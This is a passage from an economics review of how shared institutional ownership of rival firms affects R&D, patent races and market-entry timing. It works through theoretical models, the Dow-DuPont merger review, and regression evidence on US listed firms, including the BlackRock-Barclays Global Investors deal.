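At λ = 0.5 (not shown in the table), p is 0.57 for identical products. For differentiated products, research falls until λ reaches about 0.35, rises until about 0.65 and then falls again. The price stops rising once it reaches 0.85, because buyers in the middle would otherwise stop buying. Beyond that point, a higher λ only makes firms more reluctant to compete. Fully merged firms do exactly as much research as independent firms, so someone who compared only those two cases would conclude that ownership makes no difference.

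So research can rise with shared ownership even when firms learn nothing from each other. Higher prices make it more valuable to have a product at all, whereas in López and Vives's model lower sales made a cost cut less valuable. But as λ rises from 0 to 0.65 in the illustration, the price nearly triples and expected consumer surplus falls from 0.27 to 0.10. In Stenbacka and Van Moer's own simulation, which uses a different research cost, total welfare is highest at λ of about 0.65. However, every buyer in that simulation takes one unit whatever the price, so high prices only move money from buyers to firms. With ordinary demand, some buyers would drop out and the case for shared ownership would be weaker.

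At low λ, research falls in both kinds of market. Stenbacka and Van Moer also cite an empirical study by Shradha Bindal, who found that firms with similar products cut R&D more and raised prices more when common ownership increased. Her finding fits the pattern for identical products, but it doesn't show that this mechanism caused these changes.

### When one firm stops researching

Shared owners may also prefer that one firm leave the contest. If B is sure to succeed, success by A earns A a profit of θ and reduces B's profit by 1 − θ. A values this outcome at θ − λ(1 − θ), which is negative when θ is below λ/(1 + λ). In that case, A wouldn't want to add a second product even if the research were free.

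Stenbacka and Van Moer show that this condition also determines the outcome when B's success is uncertain, if each extra dollar of research removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. When θ is below λ/(1 + λ), one firm does all the research. θ never falls that low in their Cournot case, but it can with differentiated products if buyers see them as fairly close substitutes. For example, if the loss to a buyer at the far end is 0.15 instead of 0.3, their condition implies that one firm does no research for any λ between about 0.11 and 0.80.

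Total research spending and the chance that at least one firm succeeds are the same just before and just after λ crosses the threshold. But there is no longer a chance of two competing products, so profits jump and total welfare falls. Within the range where only one firm does research, further changes in λ have no effect on R&D. A study of such an industry could find no link between common ownership and research spending even though shared owners had removed a competitor.

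### Duplication and delay

Less research is not always a loss. In the patent race, two laboratories pay for the same search and only one collects the prize. Luke Taylor, who has studied venture-backed drug companies, told Knowledge at Wharton that firms in fierce patent races "tend to invest more in R&D than is good for society". He suggested that a common owner could coordinate them and cut the duplication. (A later section covers the evidence on drug projects.)

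Whether society gains from common ownership depends on how much of the discovery's value goes to the winner. Suppose the discovery is worth S to society, including the winner's prize of 1 in the patent-race illustration. The best success rate then solves h² + rh = rS. If S = 1, the winner captures the whole value, and merged firms choose the best rate. If S = 2, the best rate is 0.40, which the firms would choose at λ of about 0.69. Independent firms move too fast until S reaches about 5.5. Above that, even independent firms are too slow, so any shared ownership does harm.

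That threshold depends heavily on how much value is lost by waiting. With r = 1, independent firms are already too slow once the discovery is worth about 1.5 times the prize. Shared ownership is therefore most likely to help when waiting loses little value and the inventor captures most of the benefit, and likely to hurt in the opposite case.

A discovery is only delayed if it eventually comes, and in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model it may never come, so a second laboratory is useful in case the first fails. In the illustration with identical products, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 0.87 to 0.81. The chance that both succeed falls more, from 0.41 to 0.32. Customers are therefore less likely to get the product at all, and less likely to have two firms competing to sell it. The firms save money on research, and the second successes they give up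 would mostly have taken profit from each other.

The value of a second attempt depends on how different it is from the first. Two laboratories that each have a 50% chance of success have a 75% chance overall if their results are independent. If they follow the same approach and would fail for the same reason, the overall chance is still 50%, and closing one would only slow the research. IPdigIT (2014) distinguishes between scarce ideas and ideas that are common knowledge. If a firm abandons a scarce idea, nobody else has a substitute, but if the idea is common knowledge, someone else would probably have had it and carried it out. Which case applies cannot be inferred from profits or R&D budgets, and common owners care about the difference only as far as it affects their returns.

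### Dow and DuPont

The European Commission reviewed such a case in the merger of Dow and DuPont. Developing a pesticide requires a laboratory that can take a molecule from discovery to sale. According to Chemistry World, only three other companies worldwide covered that whole process: BASF, Bayer and Syngenta. The Commission worried that the merger would weaken innovation as well as price competition.

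In an annex to the decision, the Commission counted 17 investors who together owned about 21% of BASF, Bayer and Syngenta and between 29% and 36% of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Wilson (2019), in *Common ownership*, summarises the Commission's argument about research. A firm that spends more on R&D gives up profit now and earns it back later by competing against its rivals' products, which lowers their future profits. An investor who holds all the companies bears both losses and so has less interest in the research. The Commission also thought that ordinary market shares understated concentration, because they are calculated as if firms with the same shareholders were independent.

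This is the first of the two effects in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model, the reluctance to spoil a rival's profit. As Wilson reports it, the argument omits knowledge spillovers and the second effect, in which softer later competition makes a new product more valuable. Its conclusion is reasonable if λ and spillovers are both low, but the Commission measured neither. Wilson notes that the Commission made the argument in one paragraph without citing outside economic evidence, and that it apparently found no internal documents showing that shareholders influenced research. Campbell (2019), in *Why Common Shareholdings Should Not Be Considered in Merger Analysis*, adds that the Commission acknowledged it had no case-specific basis for choosing the control weights needed to estimate λ.

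Shared owners can also make a merger look less harmful. Campbell argues that a merger removes less competition if shared owners have already softened competition between the two firms. In the patent-race illustration, a merger of independent firms raises the expected time to discovery from 0.72 to 1.85, but at λ = 0.5 the expected time is already 1.03 before the merger. The Commission was more concerned that the remaining companies, if they also share owners, would have less reason to step up their own research after the merger.

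Common shareholding was not a basis for the outcome of the case, according to Campbell. The annex called it "an element of context" (quoted in Petit 2018). The European Commission (2017) approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business, including its global R&D organisation. The buyer was FMC, which Petit lists among the firms that had earlier given up discovering new pesticides. The sale kept a separate research organisation in the industry, but Wilson points out that FMC also had shareholders in common with its rivals.

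## Races to enter a market first

Firms in a patent race spend money to improve their chance of making a discovery. In other races the technology already exists, and each firm only decides when to pay to bring it to market. A firm that enters early has few customers to sell to, but one that waits may lose the market to a rival. Economists call it "preemption" when a firm invests earlier than it otherwise would to keep a rival from entering first. Common ownership slows both firms in the patent race, but in a race to enter a market it can make the first firm enter earlier and the second enter later.

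Zormpas and Ruble (2021), in *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership*, derive this result for two identical firms. Each holds a project that costs a fixed sum K, which the firm cannot recover. The first firm to invest (the leader) earns a monopoly profit of πM per unit of market size until the other (the follower) invests, after which each earns the duopoly profit, πD. Market size grows at an average rate μ but fluctuates randomly, with volatility σ, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r. Entry barriers keep other firms out. Neither firm learns anything from the other, so β is 0.

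### The follower waits

The leader's decision depends on how long its monopoly will last, so the solution starts with the follower. By entering, the follower gains πD but, like the second innovator in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model, counts the leader's loss at λ. Its perceived profit per unit of market size is therefore

πD − λ(πM − πD).

The follower enters when the market reaches the size

F = [κ/(κ − 1)] × (r − μ)K / [πD − λ(πM − πD)].

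The first part of the formula is a premium for waiting. It exceeds 1 because the market may grow and the firm cannot undo the investment if the market shrinks. κ is the solution greater than 1 to ½σ²κ(κ − 1) + μκ = r. Higher volatility lowers κ, which raises the premium. The second part is the market size at which perceived profits would just repay the investment. λ affects only the perceived profit.

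If λ reaches πD/(πM − πD), the follower's perceived profit is zero, so it never enters, however large the market becomes. This cut-off is below 1 whenever two competing firms earn less in total than a monopolist would.

In Cournot competition with linear demand, for example, πM = 1/4 and πD = 1/9. The follower's entry reduces the leader's profit by 5/36, so the cut-off for λ is (1/9)/(5/36), or 0.8. At λ = 0.3, the follower perceives a profit of 0.069 instead of 0.111, so it waits until the market is 1.6 times as large as it would require at λ = 0.

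The calculation holds πD fixed, which is reasonable if shared owners influence whether a firm invests but not how much it sells afterwards. If they influence both, competition after entry also softens, so πD rises from 0.111 to 0.119 at λ = 0.3 and the follower waits for a market only 1.39 times as large. Zormpas and Ruble prove that under Cournot competition this softening never fully offsets the follower's reluctance to enter, provided unit costs are constant and marginal revenue falls with output. With the softening, however, the follower eventually enters at any λ below 1.

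### The leader hurries

Once the follower enters, the two firms earn the same profit. The leader therefore gains only the monopoly profit it collects before then, but it has to pay K sooner. Entering first becomes worthwhile when the discounted monopoly profit covers the extra cost of paying early. If the follower waits longer, the leader collects monopoly profit for longer, so entering first is worthwhile in a smaller market.

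Neither firm can wait for a more comfortable moment, because the other would move just before it. The first entry therefore comes at the smallest market size, L, at which leading is no worse than following. Zormpas and Ruble show that L is the lower solution of

(L − m)/(F − m) = (L/F)^κ,

where m = (r − μ)K/πM is the size at which a permanent monopoly would just break even. L falls whenever F rises.

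A firm that places weight λ on its rival's profit cares less about entering first, because the advantage of leading over following shrinks in proportion to 1 − λ. As long as λ is below 1, this scaling does not change the sign of the advantage, which still turns positive at the same market size. The weight therefore affects the leader's timing only through the follower's delay.

The table continues the example with r = 6%, μ = 1% and σ = 20%, so κ = 2. When market size is measured in units of m, the equation for L simplifies to L = F/(F − 1).

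| λ | First entry, πD fixed | Second entry, πD fixed | First entry, softer competition | Second entry, softer competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 4.5 | 1.29 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 7.2 | 1.19 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 12.0 | 1.13 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | never | 1.05 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | never | 2.00 | never |

With these figures, the market may never become large enough for a second firm. With πD fixed, the chance that a second firm ever enters falls from 53% at λ = 0 to 40% at λ = 0.3. At the higher λ, customers get the product a little sooner but are less likely to have a choice of seller.

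### Racing away the profits

By the time the leader enters, it has given up all the potential gains from being first, which economists call rent dissipation. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that the threat of preemption leaves both firms in a two-firm race equally well off. In Zormpas and Ruble's model, this threat leaves each firm worth only as much as a follower.

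A higher λ can therefore reduce the value of both firms. The follower waits longer than is best for its own profit in order to protect the leader's, and the leader loses the benefit by entering earlier. With πD fixed, each firm in the illustration is worth 39% less at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0, and nothing from λ = 0.8 until just below 1. In López and Vives's model of cost-cutting research, by contrast, profit per firm always rises with λ. If shared ownership also softens competition after entry, each firm's value in the illustration rises by about 6% as λ increases from 0 to just under 0.2, then falls.

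At λ = 1, neither firm gains from investing first, so the race disappears. One firm invests when the market reaches 2.00, the size at which a monopolist would invest, and the two firms together are worth about two and a half times as much as two independent firms. Shared owners therefore have a strong reason to coordinate the investments directly if they can.

The jump between λ just below 1 and λ = 1 is hard to take literally. It requires firms with nearly identical interests to keep racing until they have used up the advantage of moving first, even though that advantage is already tiny. A modest cost of moving first, or an understanding between the firms, could end the race at a lower λ. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from preemption is small enough, there can also be an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late. Zormpas and Ruble exclude this outcome by assuming that the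 firms earn nothing before they invest. Firms with profitable older products may be able to delay entry together, so the prediction of earlier entry is most reliable for new markets and moderate values of λ.

### When the follower comes sooner

The follower's delay can also shrink as λ rises, if common ownership softens competition enough. This can happen when firms sell close substitutes and compete on price, because independent duopolists then earn very little and a higher λ can raise duopoly profits sharply.

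Zormpas and Ruble examine this case, measuring product similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When similarity is at most about 0.78, a higher λ always delays the follower. Between 0.78 and 0.86, raising λ shortens the delay over part of its range. At 0.85, for example, their formulas imply that the follower waits for a market about 12 times as large at λ = 0.6 as at λ = 0, but only about 3 times as large at λ = 0.9. Above 0.86, the follower waits longer as λ rises, then never enters over a range of λ, but does enter when λ is higher still. Where the follower enters sooner, the leader enters later because it expects a shorter monopoly.

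So the reversal is real but partial. In the example, a follower with any positive λ still enters later than an independent one would.

### Uncertainty and welfare

Greater volatility delays both entries at any given λ, as long as the follower would enter at all. In the illustration with λ = 0, doubling volatility from 10% to 20% raises the first entry point from 1.08 to 1.29 and the second from 3.4 to 4.5. Close to the point of entry, greater volatility also lowers the follower's value, because it worsens the follower's excessive delay. An ordinary option to invest, by contrast, becomes more valuable when the market is more volatile, because the firm can wait and invest only if the news is good.

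A higher λ brings customers the first product sooner but prolongs the monopoly, and it may also raise prices once both firms are selling. Which effect is larger depends on volatility. In the illustration with softer competition, raising λ from 0 to 0.3 cuts expected consumer surplus by about 4% when volatility is 20% but raises it by nearly 2% when volatility is 10%. This is because early entry gives up the value of waiting, which is small in a predictable market.

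Zormpas and Ruble's simulations of total welfare use Cournot competition, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 1%. When shared ownership also softens competition, welfare rises with λ until just below 1 at a volatility of 5%. At 12.5%, welfare peaks at an intermediate λ, and at 20% it is highest with no shared ownership. A full merger lowers welfare to 60%, 77% and 86% of its level under independence in the three cases, respectively. Under a merger, the first product arrives late and the second is never introduced.

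Firms, by contrast, prefer a higher λ when markets are more volatile, because volatility makes softer competition more important to them relative to the race. These are also the markets where a higher λ does society the most harm. Demand for a new technology is usually hard to predict, which puts many innovation races closer to this harmful case.

The simulations also show that, at high λ and the two higher volatility levels, welfare is greater when shared owners influence both output and investment than when they influence investment alone. Softer competition makes entry more attractive to the follower, so the monopoly ends sooner, and the benefit to society can outweigh the harm from higher duopoly prices.

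### More firms and different sizes

The leader's earlier entry depends on there being exactly two firms. *Non-monotonic entry dynamics in oligopoly with common ownership* (DeGiovanni, Ruble and Zormpas, 2026) finds that in larger industries common ownership delays the last entry, intensifies competition at the duopoly stage and delays the first entry. With three firms, the logic of the two-firm race applies to the last two places. If the third firm enters later, second place becomes more valuable, so the second firm enters sooner. This shortens the leader's monopoly and reduces the gain from being first. However, the paper also finds that when the value of waiting is high enough, the firms can coordinate at the duopoly stage, which speeds up the first entry and raises welfare.

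Another assumption is that every project is the same size. Ruble and Zormpas (2022), in *Investment timing and capacity choice with overlapping ownership*, let each firm choose its capacity as well as its date of entry. For the follower, λ has the same effect as multiplying the leader's capacity by 1 + λ. Suppose the leader builds 40% of the capacity that would drive the price to zero. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 then makes the follower wait for demand to be 1.5 times as high and build a third less capacity. At λ = 0.5, a leader that built 67% would keep the follower out for good, whereas an independent follower would eventually enter against any leader that could still charge a positive price.

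In this version, the follower never enters sooner as λ rises. The leader still enters earlier, but *Strategic capacity investment with common ownership or cross holdings*, a 2022 summary of the research, reports that the leader builds less capacity. *Strategic capacity investment with common ownership* (De Giovanni, Ruble and Zormpas, 2025) finds numerically that common ownership generally harms consumers and total welfare. The case for common ownership as a way to get products sooner is therefore weaker when firms can enter early with a small plant.

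Total output can still rise when the follower competes less aggressively. In *Overlapping Ownership, Sequential Moves and Welfare*, DeGiovanni, Ruble and Zormpas (2026) study firms that choose output one after the other. The leader produces more because it expects the follower to produce less, and total output and welfare rise if the follower keeps producing.

### Which investments fit

The two-firm model suits large investments that firms cannot reverse or build in small steps, in markets that few others can enter. American drive-in cinemas were a good example, since their owners could not easily use the land to earn other revenue in the off-season. In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) studied the spread of these cinemas across 2,713 counties between 1945 and 1957. Preemption should matter most in medium-sized markets, since small ones attract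 no rival and large ones have room for several firms whatever the first one does. The researchers measured market size by the share of warm days, because bad weather closed the cinemas, and found the predicted pattern in early entry.

Gil and colleagues then estimated how firms would have behaved without the motive to preempt. According to a summary of the published results by the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026), preemption raised early entry by up to 40% in medium-sized markets. It also raised entry costs by 5% and lowered firms' expected value by 1%. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) found that preemption played a smaller role among US hospitals buying MRI scanners. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, but mostly through business stealing, and preemption accounted for a significant but small share. Neither study measured shared ownership.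 They show that preemption exists and that its cost to firms can be modest, which limits how much any change in λ could add to it.

Evidence on common ownership and launch dates is harder to interpret. Aslan (2024), in *Common ownership and creative destruction*, found that US consumer-goods firms with more common ownership introduced new products faster. Earlier entry by leaders could explain this, but Aslan links the effect to knowledge spillovers and learning, which this model leaves out. The follower's delay may be easier to detect in markets where one established seller faces a known entrant, such as generic drugs, which a later section covers.

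The model is a poor guide to research that might fail, because in it paying K always produces a working product. It also fits badly where outsiders can enter freely. In *Free Entry in a Cournot Market with Overlapping Ownership*, Vives and Vravosinos (2025) find that with free entry, overlapping ownership can be beneficial mostly when economies of scale are substantial, so that fewer, larger firms produce much more cheaply.

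Timing also differs if the market is already large when the technology arrives. Both firms then try to invest immediately, and a higher λ raises the chance that both enter immediately rather than making the first entry earlier. Data-centre spending by AI developers, discussed in a later section, is large and hard to reverse, but developers can add capacity in stages and already sell earlier models.

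## The main test across listed US firms

Testing the theory requires measuring, for each pair of firms, how much their ownership overlaps, how much they can learn from each other's research, and how closely they compete for customers.

### How much research spills over

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measures two effects of a firm's research on other firms. It compares US listed firms by the technologies in which they patent and the industries in which they sell. A firm becomes more productive when others working on similar technologies do research, but loses business and market value when its product rivals do. The two effects can be separated because many firms share a technology but not customers. The paper also uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter the cost of research for reasons largely unrelated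 to a firm's own prospects.

They found that spillovers outweigh business stealing. In their data from 1981 to 2001, additional research earned a return of 55% for society and 21% for the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimated the two returns at 58% and 14%, a ratio of about four to one.

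The ratio of society's return to the firm's depends on how economists count the firm's return. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, October 2026) calculates a ratio of 6.24, while the accounting that Bloom and colleagues used gives 2.62 for the same economy. Their accounting credits the innovator with the output that its rivals lose, valued at the rivals' prices. Okumura argues that a firm already selling its most profitable quantity gains nothing at the margin from those extra sales, so the true private return is lower. Okumura took the earlier spillover estimates as given, so the higher ratio is not new evidence that firms learn more from each other.

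The gap between the two returns leaves room for shared owners to increase research, but part of that gap is benefits to customers, which shareholders have no reason to count. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches. Few other firms can use their results, so a higher λ gives smaller firms less reason to increase research than it gives larger ones.

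### A model in which every pair differs

*Innovation* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2024) adds ownership to this framework. It first extends the symmetric model of cost-cutting research so that every pair of firms can differ.

For two firms i and j, βᵢⱼ is the fraction of j's research that also lowers i's costs, and λᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j's profit. The similarity of their products, sᵢⱼ, is how much one more unit sold by j lowers the price of i's product. It ranges from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for near-identical ones. β and s are the same in both directions, but λ can differ because the two firms may have different main shareholders.

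Firm i's price is a − qᵢ − Σ sᵢⱼqⱼ, and its research costs γxᵢ²/2. Its best choices of output and research are

qᵢ = ½ [a − cᵢ − Σ sᵢⱼqⱼ − Σ λᵢⱼsᵢⱼqⱼ]

xᵢ = (1/γ) [qᵢ + Σ λᵢⱼβᵢⱼqⱼ],

where cᵢ is i's unit cost after everyone's research and each sum runs over all the other firms.

λ appears once in each equation, and the two terms are the conflicting motives of the symmetric model. The first lowers i's sales and so its research, by more when the products are close. The second raises i's research directly, by more when spillovers are large. If the products are unrelated, only the second effect remains and a higher λ always raises research. If there are no spillovers, only the first remains and research falls.

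The model therefore predicts that common ownership raises a firm's research when β is large enough relative to s. If all pairs of firms are alike, the condition is β > s/(2 + s(n − 1)). With identical products (s = 1), this is López and Vives's threshold of 1/(n + 1). For two firms, the threshold falls from 0.33 when their products are identical to 0.20 when they are half as close (s = 0.5).

These thresholds apply when every firm's λ rises together. The threshold is higher when only one firm's weight rises, as in the earlier example of uneven shareholdings. In a two-firm illustration with γ = 2 and λ starting at zero, the firm whose weight rises does more research only if β is above 0.27 when s is 0.5, or above 0.65 when the products are identical. The regressions relate each firm's research to its own weights, so they could understate the effect of a general rise in common ownership.

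### Four technology companies

Antón and colleagues illustrate the prediction with IBM, Intel, Motorola and Apple. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between IBM's patents and those of the others was 0.76 for Intel, 0.64 for Apple and 0.46 for Motorola, compared with 0.038 for the average pair of firms. IBM's products were close only to Apple's, with a score of 0.65, compared with 0.01 for both Intel and Motorola. An investor who owned all four firms would gain from IBM research that Intel and Motorola could use. Research that helped IBM compete with Apple would benefit the investor's IBM shares at the expense of their Apple shares.

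All four companies shared large investors. Antón and colleagues' March 2024 working paper lists the ten largest shareholders of each in 2015. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street each held between 3.8% and 8.7% of each company.

These lists allow a rough illustration of λ, assuming that control is proportional to shares and only the listed holders count. IBM then puts a weight of 0.54 on Apple's profit, 0.55 on Intel's and 0.57 on Motorola's. The weights are almost equal, yet the theory predicts different effects on IBM's research. Apple's weight on IBM's profit is higher, at 0.97, mostly because Berkshire Hathaway held 8.35% of IBM and was not among Apple's ten largest holders. Without Berkshire, IBM's weight on Apple's profit would be 0.93.

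### What the study measured

The full study covers listed US firms from 1985 to 2015. To measure technological closeness, Antón and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's patents in each technology class, then compared the shares of each pair of firms using cosine similarity. Two firms with the same mix score 1, and two with no class in common score 0. For example, a firm with 60% of its patents in one class and 40% in another scores 0.55 with a firm that patents only in the second class. The scores for each year use only patents granted by then. A second version, the Mahalanobis measure, also treats two classes as related if the same firms often patent in both.

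These scores measure the potential for spillovers, not how much firms learn, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that β is 0.64. Each pair of firms also has the same score in both directions, although a weak firm may learn more from a strong one than the reverse.

For product closeness, the study uses a measure by Hoberg and Phillips. It applies the same formula to the words that companies use to describe their business in annual reports, drawn from a vocabulary of 61,146 words. (The IBM figures above come from an older measure based on sales by industry.)

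The profit weights come from the holdings that large institutions report to the US securities regulator, filings by other large shareholders, and data on the stakes of executives and directors. The average λ between a firm and all the others is 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That average is well below the 0.70 that Vives reports for the largest US companies in 2015, partly because the sample covers earlier years and many smaller firms.

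Antón and colleagues then combined these measures into two exposures for each firm. For technology exposure, they multiplied every other firm's stock of past R&D by its technological closeness to the firm and by λ, then added up the results. Technology exposure is large when a firm's shareholders also own companies that do a lot of research in similar technologies. Product exposure is the same sum with product closeness in place of technological closeness.

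They related both exposures to three outcomes in the following year:

- R&D spending relative to the firm's assets.
- Patents weighted by citations, where a patent with no citations counts as 1 and one with the average number counts as 2.
- The market value of patents, which adds up the rise in the firm's share price over the three days after each patent is issued.

Citations track a patent's scientific value more closely than the share price does, but the share price is the better guide to what the patent is worth to its owner. A minor invention can be worth a lot to shareholders if it keeps competitors out.

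The R&D regressions include firm and year fixed effects, so they compare each firm with itself over time after removing changes common to all firms. The patent regressions replace the firm fixed effects with each firm's average patenting in the five years before it enters the sample. Both sets of regressions control for sales, capital per worker, total institutional ownership and the same two sums without λ.

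### Which shared holdings go with more innovation

The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns convert the estimates into the change associated with a doubling of each exposure.

| Outcome | Firm-years | Technology exposure | Product exposure | Technology exposure doubles | Product exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D relative to assets | 31,169 | 0.0051 (0.0023) | −0.0046 (0.0022) | +0.39 points | −0.35 points |
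| Citation-weighted patents | 28,060 | 0.072 (0.026) | −0.066 (0.026) | +5.1% | −4.5% |
| Market value of patents | 28,060 | 0.101 (0.030) | −0.102 (0.031) | +7.3% | −6.8% |

All six estimates have the predicted sign and are statistically significant. The effects are modest, since the average firm spends about 9% of its assets on R&D. The Mahalanobis measure gives similar estimates for R&D and market value and somewhat larger ones for citations.

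The two effects nearly cancel out. If every λ doubled, both exposures would double, and none of the three outcomes would change much. When Antón and colleagues replaced the exposures with a firm's average λ, they found no significant relationship with R&D or citations. They found a significant negative relationship with the market value of patents, but it was tiny. A rise of 0.15 in average λ goes with a fall of about 0.2% in that value.

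The effect differs between firms. Antón and colleagues used their estimates to predict how each firm's patents would change if every λ rose by one standard deviation (0.15). Predicted patents rose for about half the firms and fell for the other half.

They describe the firms that gain as those with high technology spillovers and little product rivalry, which the regression does not quite show. Because the exposures enter as logarithms, adding 0.15 to every λ has the largest effect where λ was low. Predicted patenting therefore rises for firms whose shareholders initially own relatively little of their technological neighbours. For illustration, a firm with an average λ of 0.10 towards technological neighbours and 0.20 towards product rivals would have 2.8% more citation-weighted patents. With the two averages swapped, it would have 2.1% fewer. The evidence therefore concerns whom a firm shares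 its owners with, and does not establish that firms with many technological neighbours respond more strongly to a general rise in common ownership.

In most versions of the test, the link with R&D is strongest after one year and weakens over the next two, while the link with patents grows until the third year. This timing is consistent with research taking time to produce patents.

In a subsample of about 4,900 firm-years from the most innovative industries, the estimates for patents hold up, but those for R&D are no longer significant. The near-zero average for citations depends on how the study treats values of λ above 1, which would mean that a firm puts more weight on another firm's profit than on its own. Antón and colleagues write that they exclude firms whose average λ exceeds 1. But a robustness table in the working paper drops these firms and has about 500 fewer firm-years than the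 main regressions, so the main results appear to include them.

Removing every pair with λ above 1 moves the coefficient on a firm's average λ in the citations regression from −0.008 to −0.444, with a standard error of 0.101. In an illustration where all of a firm's weights start at 0.16, raising them by 0.15 is then associated with 4.4% fewer citation-weighted patents, instead of 0.3% more. The link with technology exposure remains, but the link with product exposure falls by half and is significant only with the Mahalanobis measure. Removing these pairs makes almost no difference to the R&D results.

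These are correlations, and ownership may not be the cause. Antón and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for both the positive and the negative correlation. They know of no economic reason why investors who favour technological neighbours over product rivals should also prefer more innovation. But funds that buy widely into a technology because they expect its research to grow could produce the same pattern without influencing the firms.

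### The BlackRock merger

To get closer to cause and effect, Antón and colleagues needed a change in ownership unrelated to firms' research. Their earlier test for managers' pay looked at what happened when a competitor joined the S&P 500. That test fits poorly here because they measure common ownership across the whole economy, so each newcomer to the index affects every company already in it.

The main test uses BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors (BGI), the fund manager behind the iShares funds, for $13.5 billion. Barclays was raising money after the financial crisis, so the sale probably had little to do with the research plans of the companies in the two managers' portfolios. But where BlackRock had owned shares in one company and BGI in another, BlackRock now owned shares in both.

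For each pair of firms, Antón and colleagues calculated how much λ would have risen if the two managers had already been one at the end of 2008. They then compared changes in innovation after the deal in three ways:

- **By the rise in λ.** They compared the quarter of firms with the largest rise in average λ with the quarter with the smallest, and asked whether the difference depended on the firms' technological neighbours and product rivals.
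- **By the rise in both exposures.** They made the same comparison between firms where both technology and product exposure rose sharply and firms where both rose little.
- **By opposite exposures.** They compared firms with a large rise in technology exposure and a small one in product exposure with firms in the reverse position. Theory predicts that innovation should rise at the first group relative to the second.

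| Comparison | R&D relative to assets | Citation-weighted patents | Market value of patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in λ: technology effect | 0.006 (0.006) | 0.056 (0.166) | 0.515 (0.247) |
| Rise in λ: product effect | −0.014 (0.020) | 0.187 (0.345) | −0.611 (0.371) |
| Rise in both exposures: technology effect | 0.011 (0.012) | 0.194 (0.223) | 0.620 (0.315) |
| Rise in both exposures: product effect | −0.005 (0.015) | 0.017 (0.190) | −0.089 (0.195) |
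| Opposite exposures | −0.001 (0.004) | 0.628 (0.314) | 0.287 (0.402) |

Only three of the fifteen estimates are significant at the 5% level, and each is only about twice its standard error. All three concern patents and have the predicted positive sign. Antón and colleagues prefer the last two comparisons, but one shows an effect on the market value of patents and not on citations, while the other shows an effect on citations and not on market value.

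No comparison shows an effect on R&D spending, but this is weak evidence against an effect because the test is imprecise. The comparison of opposite exposures is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 percentage points in the ratio of R&D to assets to a rise of about 0.7 points. The main regressions suggest that even doubling an exposure changes the ratio by only about 0.4 points, which this test could easily miss. The estimate for citations is no more precise. If it comes from the same kind of model as the main regressions, it implies 87% more citation-weighted patents, with a 95% range from about 1% to nearly 250% more.

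There is also no robust evidence that shared ownership between product rivals reduced innovation. In the first comparison, the estimate for the market value of patents is negative but significant only at the 10% level, and in the second it is close to zero. Antón and colleagues leave open whether the weak result reflects measurement error, too little data or no strong effect.

The published article is more cautious about the BlackRock merger than the working paper, although the estimates are the same. Antón and colleagues wrote in the working paper's abstract that their results persist when they use only the variation from the merger, but in the published abstract they wrote that some of the results do. They also changed "consistent with" causal effects to "somewhat consistent". In both versions they conclude that the effect appears in patents' market value but not in citations, which overlooks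 the comparison of opposite exposures.

If the effect on patents is real, firms got more from the same research spending. Shared owners might have reduced duplication, which a later section examines for drug projects. Antón and colleagues also suggest that managers may not bother to enforce patents against other firms their shareholders own. Knowledge would then spread without anyone spending more on research.

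Antón and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should distinguish between common ownership of product rivals and common ownership of firms that merely use related technologies. This distinction makes sense for a pair like IBM and Intel, but it gives less guidance on IBM and Apple, which were close in both products and technology. The study also does not measure prices or output, so it cannot show whether customers gain.

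### Why average effects disagree

Other studies, several of which Antón and colleagues summarise, have looked for a single average effect and reached different results. Chiao, Qiu and Wang (2021) found that common ownership was associated with fewer patents, fewer citations and less R&D in a US sample ending in 2008. Gibbon and Schain (2021), using European data, linked it to citation-weighted patents in high-technology industries and to higher markups of price over cost in low-technology ones. Borochin, Yang and Zhang (2020) found that whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the type of institution that linked the firms.

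The studies may disagree partly because they measure common ownership differently. Chiao and colleagues used an industry-wide index of the part of market concentration that comes from shared shareholders. It counts links between firms in the same industry but leaves out links between firms like IBM and Intel, which shared technology but few customers. The index therefore captures more of the harm from business stealing than of the benefit from spillovers, and the theory would predict a negative average.

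The index has another weakness as a test of innovation because it depends on market shares. A firm that innovates successfully gains market share, so innovation can change the measure of common ownership even if no investor buys or sells a share.

Gibbon and Schain used the same kind of index, so the measure alone cannot explain why their result differs. But they separated high-technology industries from the rest. Competitors in high-technology industries are more likely to learn from each other's research, so a positive link there fits the theory. In a sample that mixes both kinds of industry, the average link depends on the share of firms in each.

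The type of owner may matter, but an estimate of λ based on shares alone assigns equal influence to a passive index fund and an active investor with the same stake. If their influence differs, two samples with the same average λ could show different effects on innovation.

National trends are even harder to interpret. Antón and colleagues cite Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) among the studies documenting that competition, business dynamism and innovation have declined together in the US economy. Common ownership grew over the same decades, but so did market concentration, and either could have reduced firms' incentive to invest.

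## Evidence that shared owners spread knowledge and settle patent conflicts

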